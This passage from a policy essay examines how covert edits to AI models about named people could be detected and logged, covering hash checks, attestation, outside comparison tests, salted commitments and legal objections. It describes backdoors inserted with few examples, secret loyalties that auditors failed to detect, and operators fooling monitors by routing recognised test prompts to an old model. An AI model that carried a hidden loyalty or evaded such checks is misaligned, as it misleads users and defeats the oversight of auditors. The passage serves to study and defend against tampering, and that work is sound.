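| Chauvin and colleagues, with the letter "x" | Token probabilities, now and earlier | AUC of 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, with tied tokens | Ordinary answers, now and earlier | AUC of 0.9, at $2.20 a year |
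| Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF* | Five prompts from the model's owner | Caught at least 99.2% of altered models |
| Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF* | Five prompts from the model's owner | Up to 98.8% accuracy for very light adapter training |

AUC is the chance that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. The rates from Zhu and colleagues are averages over providers that send anywhere from none to all of their users' questions to the altered model. Their test allows 5 percent false alarms, so a rate of 5 percent is no better than guessing.

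These tests mostly used general changes, such as compression or training on ordinary conversations, rather than edits about a person. A ROME edit might leave the answer to "x" nearly unchanged, because it targets one subject's key. A filter that reacts only to a senator's name would not change it at all. A new line in the system prompt is easier to catch, since the model processes it in every conversation. But testers usually monitor the API, and the instruction about Musk and Trump was in the version of Grok that ordinary users saw.

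Very light adapter training is also hard to detect. Chauvin and colleagues found that, in one small model, 16 steps of adapter training changed the weights less than a thousandth as much as 16 steps of ordinary training. Teaching a model a whole false biography with an adapter would take far more training, so it should be easier to detect.

### What each technique covers

| Technique | Weights | Adapters | Activation steering | System prompt | Output filter | Retrieval |
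|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature on the model files | Yes | If among the signed files | No | No | No | No |
| Modelwrap's check of the weights | Yes, while loading | If packaged with the weights | No | No | No | No |
| Attestation of all software and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, if readers can inspect the code | If fixed in the settings | If it runs inside the enclave | The search software, but not the web pages |
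| Comparison from outside | Often | Often, if the change is large | If it affects the test questions | Often | If a test question triggers it | If a test question triggers a search |

A public log can cover all six, but it shows only the changes the operator records there. A filter in the operator's app is especially hard to cover, because it acts after the answer has left the enclave. Signing each answer inside the enclave, as Sharif's draft would allow, would expose a filter that reworded an answer, but a filter that withheld the answer would look like a technical fault.

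None of these techniques can show from a hash alone that a change concerned a person. Retraining Gemini would change its hash whether or not someone had inserted a false story about Senator Blackburn. Saving the same weights in a different format would also change the hash. To find out what a change was for, outsiders need a written explanation and a way to test it.

### An edit record for one person

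The record below is an illustration, and the operator, the schoolteacher Jane Example and all the figures are invented. A model's answers to users have included the claim that she was convicted of fraud, and she has asked the operator to correct this.

| Field | Content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 6, 2026 | Everyone |
| Intervention point | Weights, by further training | Everyone |
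| Model hash before and after | 7c1e…, b904… | Everyone |
| Ordered by | Head of the privacy team | Everyone (the employee's name is sealed) |
| Legal ground | Request to correct inaccurate data, GDPR Article 16 | Everyone |
| Person | Jane Example, born 1981 | Sealed |
| Purpose | Remove a false claim of a fraud conviction | Sealed |
| "Does she have a criminal conviction?", in 20 wordings | "Yes" 14 times before, 0 times after | Sealed |
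| Ten other questions about her | 8 right before, 8 right after | Sealed |
| Questions about ten people with similar names | 9 right before, 9 right after | Sealed |
| Commitment to the sealed fields | 3fa2… | Everyone |

The test questions matter most. Given the spillover in the FOE tests, a record that covered only the fraud claim could miss serious damage. An auditor could also use the questions to expose a lie. If the operator had really used the update to plant a rumour about the teacher, putting the same questions to both versions would give different results from those in the record. This check requires the operator to keep the old weights, and the two hashes prove that it has handed over the right ones.

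When an operator edits a system prompt or filter, the record would instead contain hashes of the old and new text or software. The operator could seal the text as well, since an instruction about a person usually contains the person's name.

### Keeping the name sealed

The public can see the commitment without learning whom the record is about, which answers part of the privacy objection that Holmen's case raised. The operator calculates it as

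commitment = SHA-256(salt + sealed fields)

The *salt* is a long random number, which is essential when the sealed text is easy to guess. If the operator hashed only a name, a stranger could hash every name on a list and look for a match. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could hash eight billion names in eight seconds. With a random 256-bit salt, the stranger would also have to guess the salt, which is practically impossible. Each record needs its own salt so that two entries about the same teacher don't have matching hashes.

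To open the record, the operator reveals the salt and the sealed fields. Anyone who receives them can recalculate the hash and compare it with the commitment in the log. The operator can't pretend the record was about someone else, because it would have to find another name and salt with the same hash.

The operator could send the teacher her salt with its reply to her request. If the false claim came back, she could use the salt to prove what the operator had done. She could also choose never to open the record, though a regulator or court could order the operator to open it. The operator could deposit an encrypted copy of the salt with the regulator when it makes the entry, in case it later claimed to have lost the original. Readers could still guess a name if a newspaper reported someone's complaint on Monday and a correction appeared in the log on Tuesday, so the operator might publish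 its entries in monthly batches.

This arrangement does little for a senator who never asked for an edit. Nobody has sent her a salt, and she can't tell which of a thousand commitments concern her, if any do. Meiklejohn and colleagues have a tool for a similar problem, proving whether a given document was in a model's training data without revealing the rest. It relies on a *verifiable random function*, which gives every input one fixed label:

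label = H(name)^k

H turns the name into an element of a mathematical group, and k is the operator's secret key. Only the operator can calculate the label, but it can prove that the label is correct without revealing k. If each log entry carried such a label, the senator could identify herself to the operator and receive her label with a proof that the log does or does not contain it. Strangers couldn't use the log to look up people like Holmen. A proof that no entry exists would show only that the operator hadn't recorded an edit about the senator.

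### Erasing a record from a log that nobody can rewrite

If the teacher later wanted her record erased, the operator couldn't delete the entry without changing the root, but it could destroy the sealed fields and every copy of the salt. The entry would remain as an unreadable number, and the tree's calculations would still work.

It is unclear whether European regulators would accept this as erasure. While the salt exists, the operator can link the commitment to the teacher, so the commitment is probably personal data in the operator's hands. Once nobody has the salt or the sealed fields, the argument that the commitment still identifies her is weak, especially after the EU Court of Justice ruled that whether data identifies someone depends on who can realistically make the link. The date and legal ground would stay in the log and might identify someone in an unusual case.

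The labels that would help a senator find her entries also make it harder to erase her from the log. The operator uses the same key for everyone, so it can't destroy the key for just one person, and it could recalculate her label whenever someone supplied her name. An operator therefore has to choose between letting people find their own entries and letting them be fully erased. It could compromise by labelling only entries about candidates and officials.

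Erasure could also destroy evidence. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data needed to meet a legal obligation or for a legal claim. If a law required operators to keep these records for a fixed period, a politician probably couldn't use that right to hide that a chatbot company had removed a true story at her request.

### When the operator doesn't record an edit

The simplest way to defeat an edit log is to leave an edit out of it. An attested pipeline could make this difficult if the software in the enclave loaded weights, adapters and system prompts only with proof that their hashes were in the public log. To add an unrecorded instruction about a candidate, the operator would have to change this software, which would change the hash in the attestation report. Modelwrap already implements part of this by making the software reject weights that don't match a published root.

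Such a pipeline might have kept the instruction about Musk and Trump out of Grok's prompt. If the software had also required signatures from two employees, one engineer could not have changed the prompt alone, and xAI could have proved who made any change.

However, somebody has to check the attestation reports. Most people use a chatbot through the operator's app, which could skip the check or hide a failure, so independent monitors would need to connect to the same servers with their own software. The pipeline also guarantees only that a log entry exists, so an operator could plant a lie about a senator and describe the change as a routine safety update.

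Audits can catch false descriptions. Tinfoil (2026) describes a "clean room", an enclave to which a developer brings its weights and an auditor brings test questions. Neither side sees what the other brought, and the auditor leaves with only the results. Tinfoil worked on this with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, who wanted to test the weights of leading models. An auditor could use such a room to put the FOE questions to the versions before and after a "routine" update. The developer couldn't prepare for the questions, and Google wouldn't have to release Gemini's weights. But the auditor would have to ask about the right people, and might not think to include a school board candidate.

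An auditor can use tests from outside to decide where to look. Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, including one to Grok 4. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. In the later study with tied tokens, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. According to the public change log of the hosting company Together AI, one of these occurred because the company had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

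With an edit log, outsiders could routinely compare the changes they detect in a model's answers with the edits its operator recorded. A detected change with no log entry on that date would give an auditor reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that the operator had hidden an edit, because new hardware or software can also shift those answers.

An operator that expected to be tested could try to fool the monitors by recognising the letter "x" as a test and sending that prompt to the old model. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary questions, which are harder to identify as tests, but they did not try their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

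Penalties would have to deter the hidden edits that the pipeline and the audits miss. If an operator thinks it has a one in twenty chance of getting caught, a fine deters it only if the fine is more than twenty times what it gains from the hidden edit. A signed log makes lies easier to punish than omissions, because an operator that leaves out an edit can say that it forgot or that the change was too small to record, while a signed false description is evidence that the operator can't withdraw.

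## Arguments for and against a duty to record edits about people

Operators could start keeping edit logs with existing tools, but few people have argued that the law should make them do so. The closest proposals come from researchers who worry about tampering in general, and most are voluntary. No one seems to have published an argument for a legal duty to record edits about named people, so the case for one has to draw on arguments for related ideas.

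### The case for verifiable edits

Youssef and colleagues make the most developed argument, in a position paper for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML. They argue that knowledge editing is dangerous because the tools are precise and need little computing power, researchers have already demonstrated harmful uses, websites let anyone republish an altered model, and hardly anyone checks for edits.

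Some of these harmful uses go beyond false facts. An editor could give a bank's model a *backdoor*, a hidden rule triggered by a certain phrase, so that it approves any loan application containing that phrase. Youssef and colleagues cite a method that inserts a backdoor in two minutes with as few as 15 examples, and further training does not remove it. They also imagine an attacker who publishes a model that is better at summarising the news but also contains a political edit. People would download it for the summaries and have no reason to look for the edit.

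They make three proposals. First, somebody should verify that a published model results only from the training its publisher describes, such as fine-tuning or an adapter. They do not explain how. Repeating the training is the obvious way, but it could cost as much as the original and might not produce identical weights.

Their second proposal is the private key for editing described earlier, which the developer could keep or share with trusted organisations.

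Third, hosting websites could offer an "Edit Declaration Badge" to publishers who disclose how they edited a model and which facts they changed. The websites would also feature these models prominently in their collections. The badge would be optional because mandatory checks would be hard to carry out. But someone who had planted a lie could declare a few harmless corrections and leave out the lie, and the badge would then make the model look more trustworthy.

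Youssef and colleagues also answer three opposing views:

- *Editing makes models unusable.* They reply that researchers have already fixed many of the side effects, which later work partly supports.
- *Most people use closed models such as ChatGPT, which outsiders can't edit.* They reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer open models, and that a journalist's articles can reach millions of people who never used the model. Employees can also edit closed models.
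- *Unedited models are already biased and wrong, so editing adds no new risk.* They reply that edits can be more targeted and more severe, and that detectors built to find systematic bias may miss them. The spillover in the FOE tests complicates this reply, since a detector could look for it.

### Hidden loyalties to a person

A model could also learn to favour someone in general, without anyone specifying each false answer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) calls this a *secret loyalty*: the model's outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests, and nobody has disclosed this to users, auditors or operators. The actor could be a government or an executive at the company that built the model.

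*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views would not meet that definition if xAI was right that it arose by accident, but the researchers use it to illustrate what such a loyalty might look like.

Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to favour a chosen actor under specific conditions. Auditors who could only chat with the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones at realistic levels of access. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. These loyalties were narrow, and it is an open question whether anyone could build a model that looks for its own opportunities to help a politician.

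The researchers think that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with loyalties that a company discloses, which supports recording edits. But a person installing a secret loyalty would leave it out of the log. The researchers also recommend that, by default, AI companies trust nobody with access to the training process, not even executives.

*AI Integrity* (2026) reaches similar conclusions out of concern for US national security. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging, programmes to guard against insiders, and auditable records of the data a developer used and where it came from. They doubt market incentives will produce enough of these measures, but the security standards they want the government to write would be voluntary.

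Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying kind of subversion, because standard tests can detect it fairly easily. Such tests may catch a model that praises the Chinese Communist Party in every conversation, but the argument is less convincing for an edit about one politician, since the FOE edits hardly changed Llama's scores on general benchmarks.

A better test would compare answers about the suspected beneficiary with answers about similar people. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports a related pattern: some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators in particular. Such a pattern need not be deliberate, and a record of the training could help show whether it was.

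### Is liability for harmful answers enough?

Of the main objections to a duty, only the free-speech one has a prominent advocate, xAI, which raised it against a different disclosure law. No one seems to have published the others in the form given here.

One objection to this duty is that the harm comes from a model's answers, however they arose. ChatGPT invented a murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who would have been no better off if an employee had planted it. Courts could make operators pay for false and damaging answers and let operators decide how to prevent them. This would also cover hallucinations, which probably cause most false accusations and would never appear in an edit log.

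This argument is persuasive for private people if liability stops depending on who was at fault. But it still does under American law, as in the cases of Robby Starbuck and James Keene, and an edit log could help determine fault.

Liability also requires a victim who knows about the answer and can sue over it. Grok's hidden instruction about Musk and Trump made both men look better, so neither had reason to complain. A user who received the misleading answer would struggle to show a loss. If a model falsely told users that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy, she could lose votes, but the claim might not be defamatory, since many people hold that view. Even if she could sue, the ruling would probably come long after the election.

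### No neutral starting point

A second objection is that operators influence answers about every politician when they choose training data and decide which answers to reward. Recording only the later edits could suggest that the earlier answers were neutral.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, provide the best evidence that they are not. They gave 19 models the names of 3,991 political figures, including activists, generals and writers as well as politicians. All were born after 1850, and all had Wikipedia summaries in the six official languages of the United Nations. The test had two stages:

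1. The researchers asked a model to describe someone, as in "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without revealing that they were interested in its opinion.
2. They put the description into a new conversation with the same model and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

They repeated this in each of the six languages that a model supported, and converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1. To compare groups, they also labelled the people using 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union.

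American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese differed most on political figures and activists. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The same model could also describe the same person more warmly in one language than in another.

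Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and environmental protection, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model favoured economic planning more than Alibaba's did.

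These results have some weaknesses. Each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could write equally warm accounts of Snowden and still give them different ratings. The scores for regions are also relative. If every region's models described corrupt politicians negatively, the region whose models did so least negatively would seem to favour them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Buyl and colleagues did not investigate what caused the differences.

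Buyl and colleagues would rather have rules that make developers disclose the choices affecting a model's political leanings than rules that enforce neutrality, which they warn governments could abuse. One of them, Tijl De Bie, compares AI to the press in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. He argues that journalism can't be free of values either, so democracies protect its freedom. He suggests doing the same for AI while preventing monopolies.

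An edit log records how a model differs from its previous version, so it does not need a neutral starting point. If a model describes a senator warmly in June and coldly in July, comparing the two versions shows the change whether or not either description was fair. The starting point can also be the raw model, before the training that turns it into a chatbot. In tests of seven open models, six leaned further towards their developer's country or region after that training.

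The objection is stronger for broad changes. xAI's July 2025 instruction about biased media sources could have altered Grok's answers about hundreds of politicians without naming any of them. If operators only had to record edits that name someone, they could avoid the duty by making broad changes. But a duty to record everything that affects answers about people would cover nearly every update.

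The law could set different rules for edits about a particular person and for general updates. Operators would log any instruction, filter or training text written to change answers about a particular person. For general updates, they would ask the old and new versions of the model the same questions about many politicians and report how the answers changed. People would argue about which politicians and questions to include, but nobody would have to decide which answers were neutral.

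### The right to modify open models

People who download an open model usually have permission to change it. A novelist might train one to write satire about a president, and a researcher might plant false facts to study how models store them. A rule requiring them to log these edits would burden private work that affects nobody else and would be almost impossible to enforce. It could also favour large companies, which have lawyers and compliance staff.

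A duty could avoid most of this by applying only when someone offers an altered model to others. Mithril Security harmed nobody by changing GPT-J on its own computers, and the risk began when it uploaded the altered model under a misleading name. Licences already make a similar distinction. EleutherAI released GPT-J under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who passes on changed files to mark them as changed, though it does not require them to explain the change.

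California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it also covers people who substantially modify a model, including by fine-tuning, and release it to the public. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open models. But a modification counts only if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, so adding a single false claim about a politician would probably not qualify.

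The private key that Youssef and colleagues propose conflicts with the right to modify much more than a log does. A log would let people edit a model as long as they recorded their changes, whereas a key would let the original developer decide who could edit it. If the developer had slanted the model, others might be unable to correct it.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, the most serious legal obstacle is the First Amendment. A newspaper can rewrite a profile of a senator without publishing the earlier drafts. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. An operator could argue that deciding how its model should describe a senator is the same kind of editorial judgment.

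Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts use three tests when a law makes a company publish information:

- *Strict scrutiny* requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Laws rarely survive this test.
- *Intermediate scrutiny*, for commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without demanding more than necessary.
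- *Zauderer review*, the easiest test, allows requirements to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

The lawsuit *xAI v. Bonta* could show which test applies to AI. xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak and gives its trade secrets to rivals. According to the National Law Review, it also argues that consumers care more about how a product performs than about technical details of its training. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the summaries probably counted as commercial speech that helps people compare models. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision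 by November 28.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could affect disclosure laws across the country. On the other side, Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about products. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* compares California's training data summaries to an ingredient label. An edit log would reveal more, since it would be closer to a dated list of every change to the recipe.

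Earlier rulings suggest how to write a law that might survive in court. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges objected to making companies address politically charged categories, but suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing policies. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the same court in November 2026 let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report financial risks from climate change.

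The facts in an edit record, such as the date, the hashes and where the operator intervened, would therefore be easier to require than opinions about the edit. A form that required xAI to say whether an instruction about Trump was "biased" or "misinformation" would invite a challenge. The text of the instruction falls between the two, because it is a fact about the product but may also express the company's political judgment.

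### Cost and false assurance

Calculating hashes costs almost nothing, but people have to write the records and check them. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests a month to correct or remove information, and each record takes 15 minutes. The records would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time employees. A large company could afford this and automate much of it, since it already has to review the requests. A small business with its own chatbot might instead refuse to make corrections, which would hurt the people the duty is meant to protect.

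The log might also reassure people more than it should. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an operator has planted a lie about a senator, and an operator that did so would leave it out of the log 90 percent of the time. If the log has no entry about her, the chance that the model contains a planted lie is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percent, hardly lower than before. If attestation and audits meant that an operator could hide only 20 percent of such edits, the same calculation would give 0.2 percent. An empty log is therefore only as reassuring as the checks behind it, and an operator should not be able to advertise it as proof that nobody has altered the model.

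xAI's argument that consumers have little use for technical details applies here too, since few voters would ever read a log. But they would not have to. A handful of users exposed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, and reporters spread the news. Opposing campaigns would also have a strong reason to read a log in an election year.

### What a model should tell its users

If few people read the log, the model itself could tell users that someone has changed an answer. Finke and Casper quote two company principles that come close to requiring this, though neither requires the model to announce an edit. Anthropic's constitution states that Claude should not "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users". OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts, but it is arguable whether this wording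 covers an answer that serves the operator's agenda.

A model can report an edit only if information about it reaches the model. It could mention an instruction in its system prompt but not an external filter, and it can only sometimes detect activation steering. After a weight edit, the model gives the false answer as it would any other, and the failed interrogations in the secret-loyalty experiments suggest that asking the model about the edit would not help much.

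Philosophical work on trust gives a reason to place the duty on the operator instead. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk, but if he had slept in, he would have disappointed them without betraying their trust. Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that someone who tells you something also takes responsibility for its truth. Neither was writing about chatbots, but a model with an undetected lie in its weights can't take responsibility for the truth of what it tells users. The company that planted the lie can, and would be the one betraying their trust.

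Another argument is against telling users about accurate corrections. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey described a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Lackey argues that the pupils still gain knowledge. Similarly, someone who reads a true biography of Holmen learns the truth without knowing that OpenAI corrected it. Telling every user about the correction would add little to their knowledge and make some of them wonder what the original answer had been.

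Whether users are notified should therefore depend on the kind of edit. If an operator withholds information about a candidate, users need to know that the answer is incomplete. If it corrects a private person's biography, a sealed record is enough. The operator's app could generate the notice directly from the log, since a notice written by the model could be hallucinated.

### From voluntary declarations to bans

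Governments could choose among four increasingly strict options: voluntary declarations, a private log that regulators can inspect, a public log, and a ban on certain edits. The objections apply more strongly to some options than to others.

| Objection | Voluntary declaration | Private log | Public log | Ban on certain edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability is enough | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes, where defamation law already applies |
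| No neutral starting point | Hardly | When deciding what to record | When deciding what to record | Strongly, if it covers slant |
| Right to modify open models | No | If it covers private use | If it covers private use | Strongly, if it covers private use |
| Free speech | No | Somewhat | Strongly | Strongly |
| Cost | Little | Yes | Yes | Mostly for investigations |
| False assurance | Strongly | Less, with audits | Less, with audits | If nobody can detect violations |
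| Privacy | If it names people | Less | Strongly, unless names are sealed | Hardly |

Voluntary declarations, such as Youssef and colleagues' badge and the security standards that Banerjee and Aarne want, have the most published support. They raise the fewest objections because they require so little. They would help honest developers build a reputation, but an operator with something to hide could choose not to take part.

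A private log would reveal less about people like Holmen, and some European documentation rules already come close to requiring one. Such a requirement might still face a free-speech challenge. In 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. A private log would also give the government a way to pressure operators. A regulator appointed by the president could ask why a chatbot had become more critical of the president, and the public might never find out. Letting courts or an independent election authority inspect the log would reduce this risk.

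A public log would let journalists and rival campaigns check edits without relying on a regulator. It could apply fully to candidates and officials and keep other people's names sealed. Buyl and colleagues want openness about design choices, which supports something like this, though they did not propose an edit log. Of the three kinds of record, a public log would face the strongest privacy and compelled-speech objections, so a law would have to limit it to facts.

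A ban could cover operators that knowingly plant a false claim about a real person and present it to users as true. It would need exceptions for satire, fiction and research, including experiments like FOE. In the United States, falsehood alone would probably not justify a ban. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and several justices stressed the lack of a link to a specific harm. A ban limited to false claims that damage someone's reputation would be legally safer, but it would add little to defamation law and would miss most false claims that reverse a person's policy positions. Prosecutors would also have to prove that somebody planted the claim on purpose, which would be very difficult without a log.
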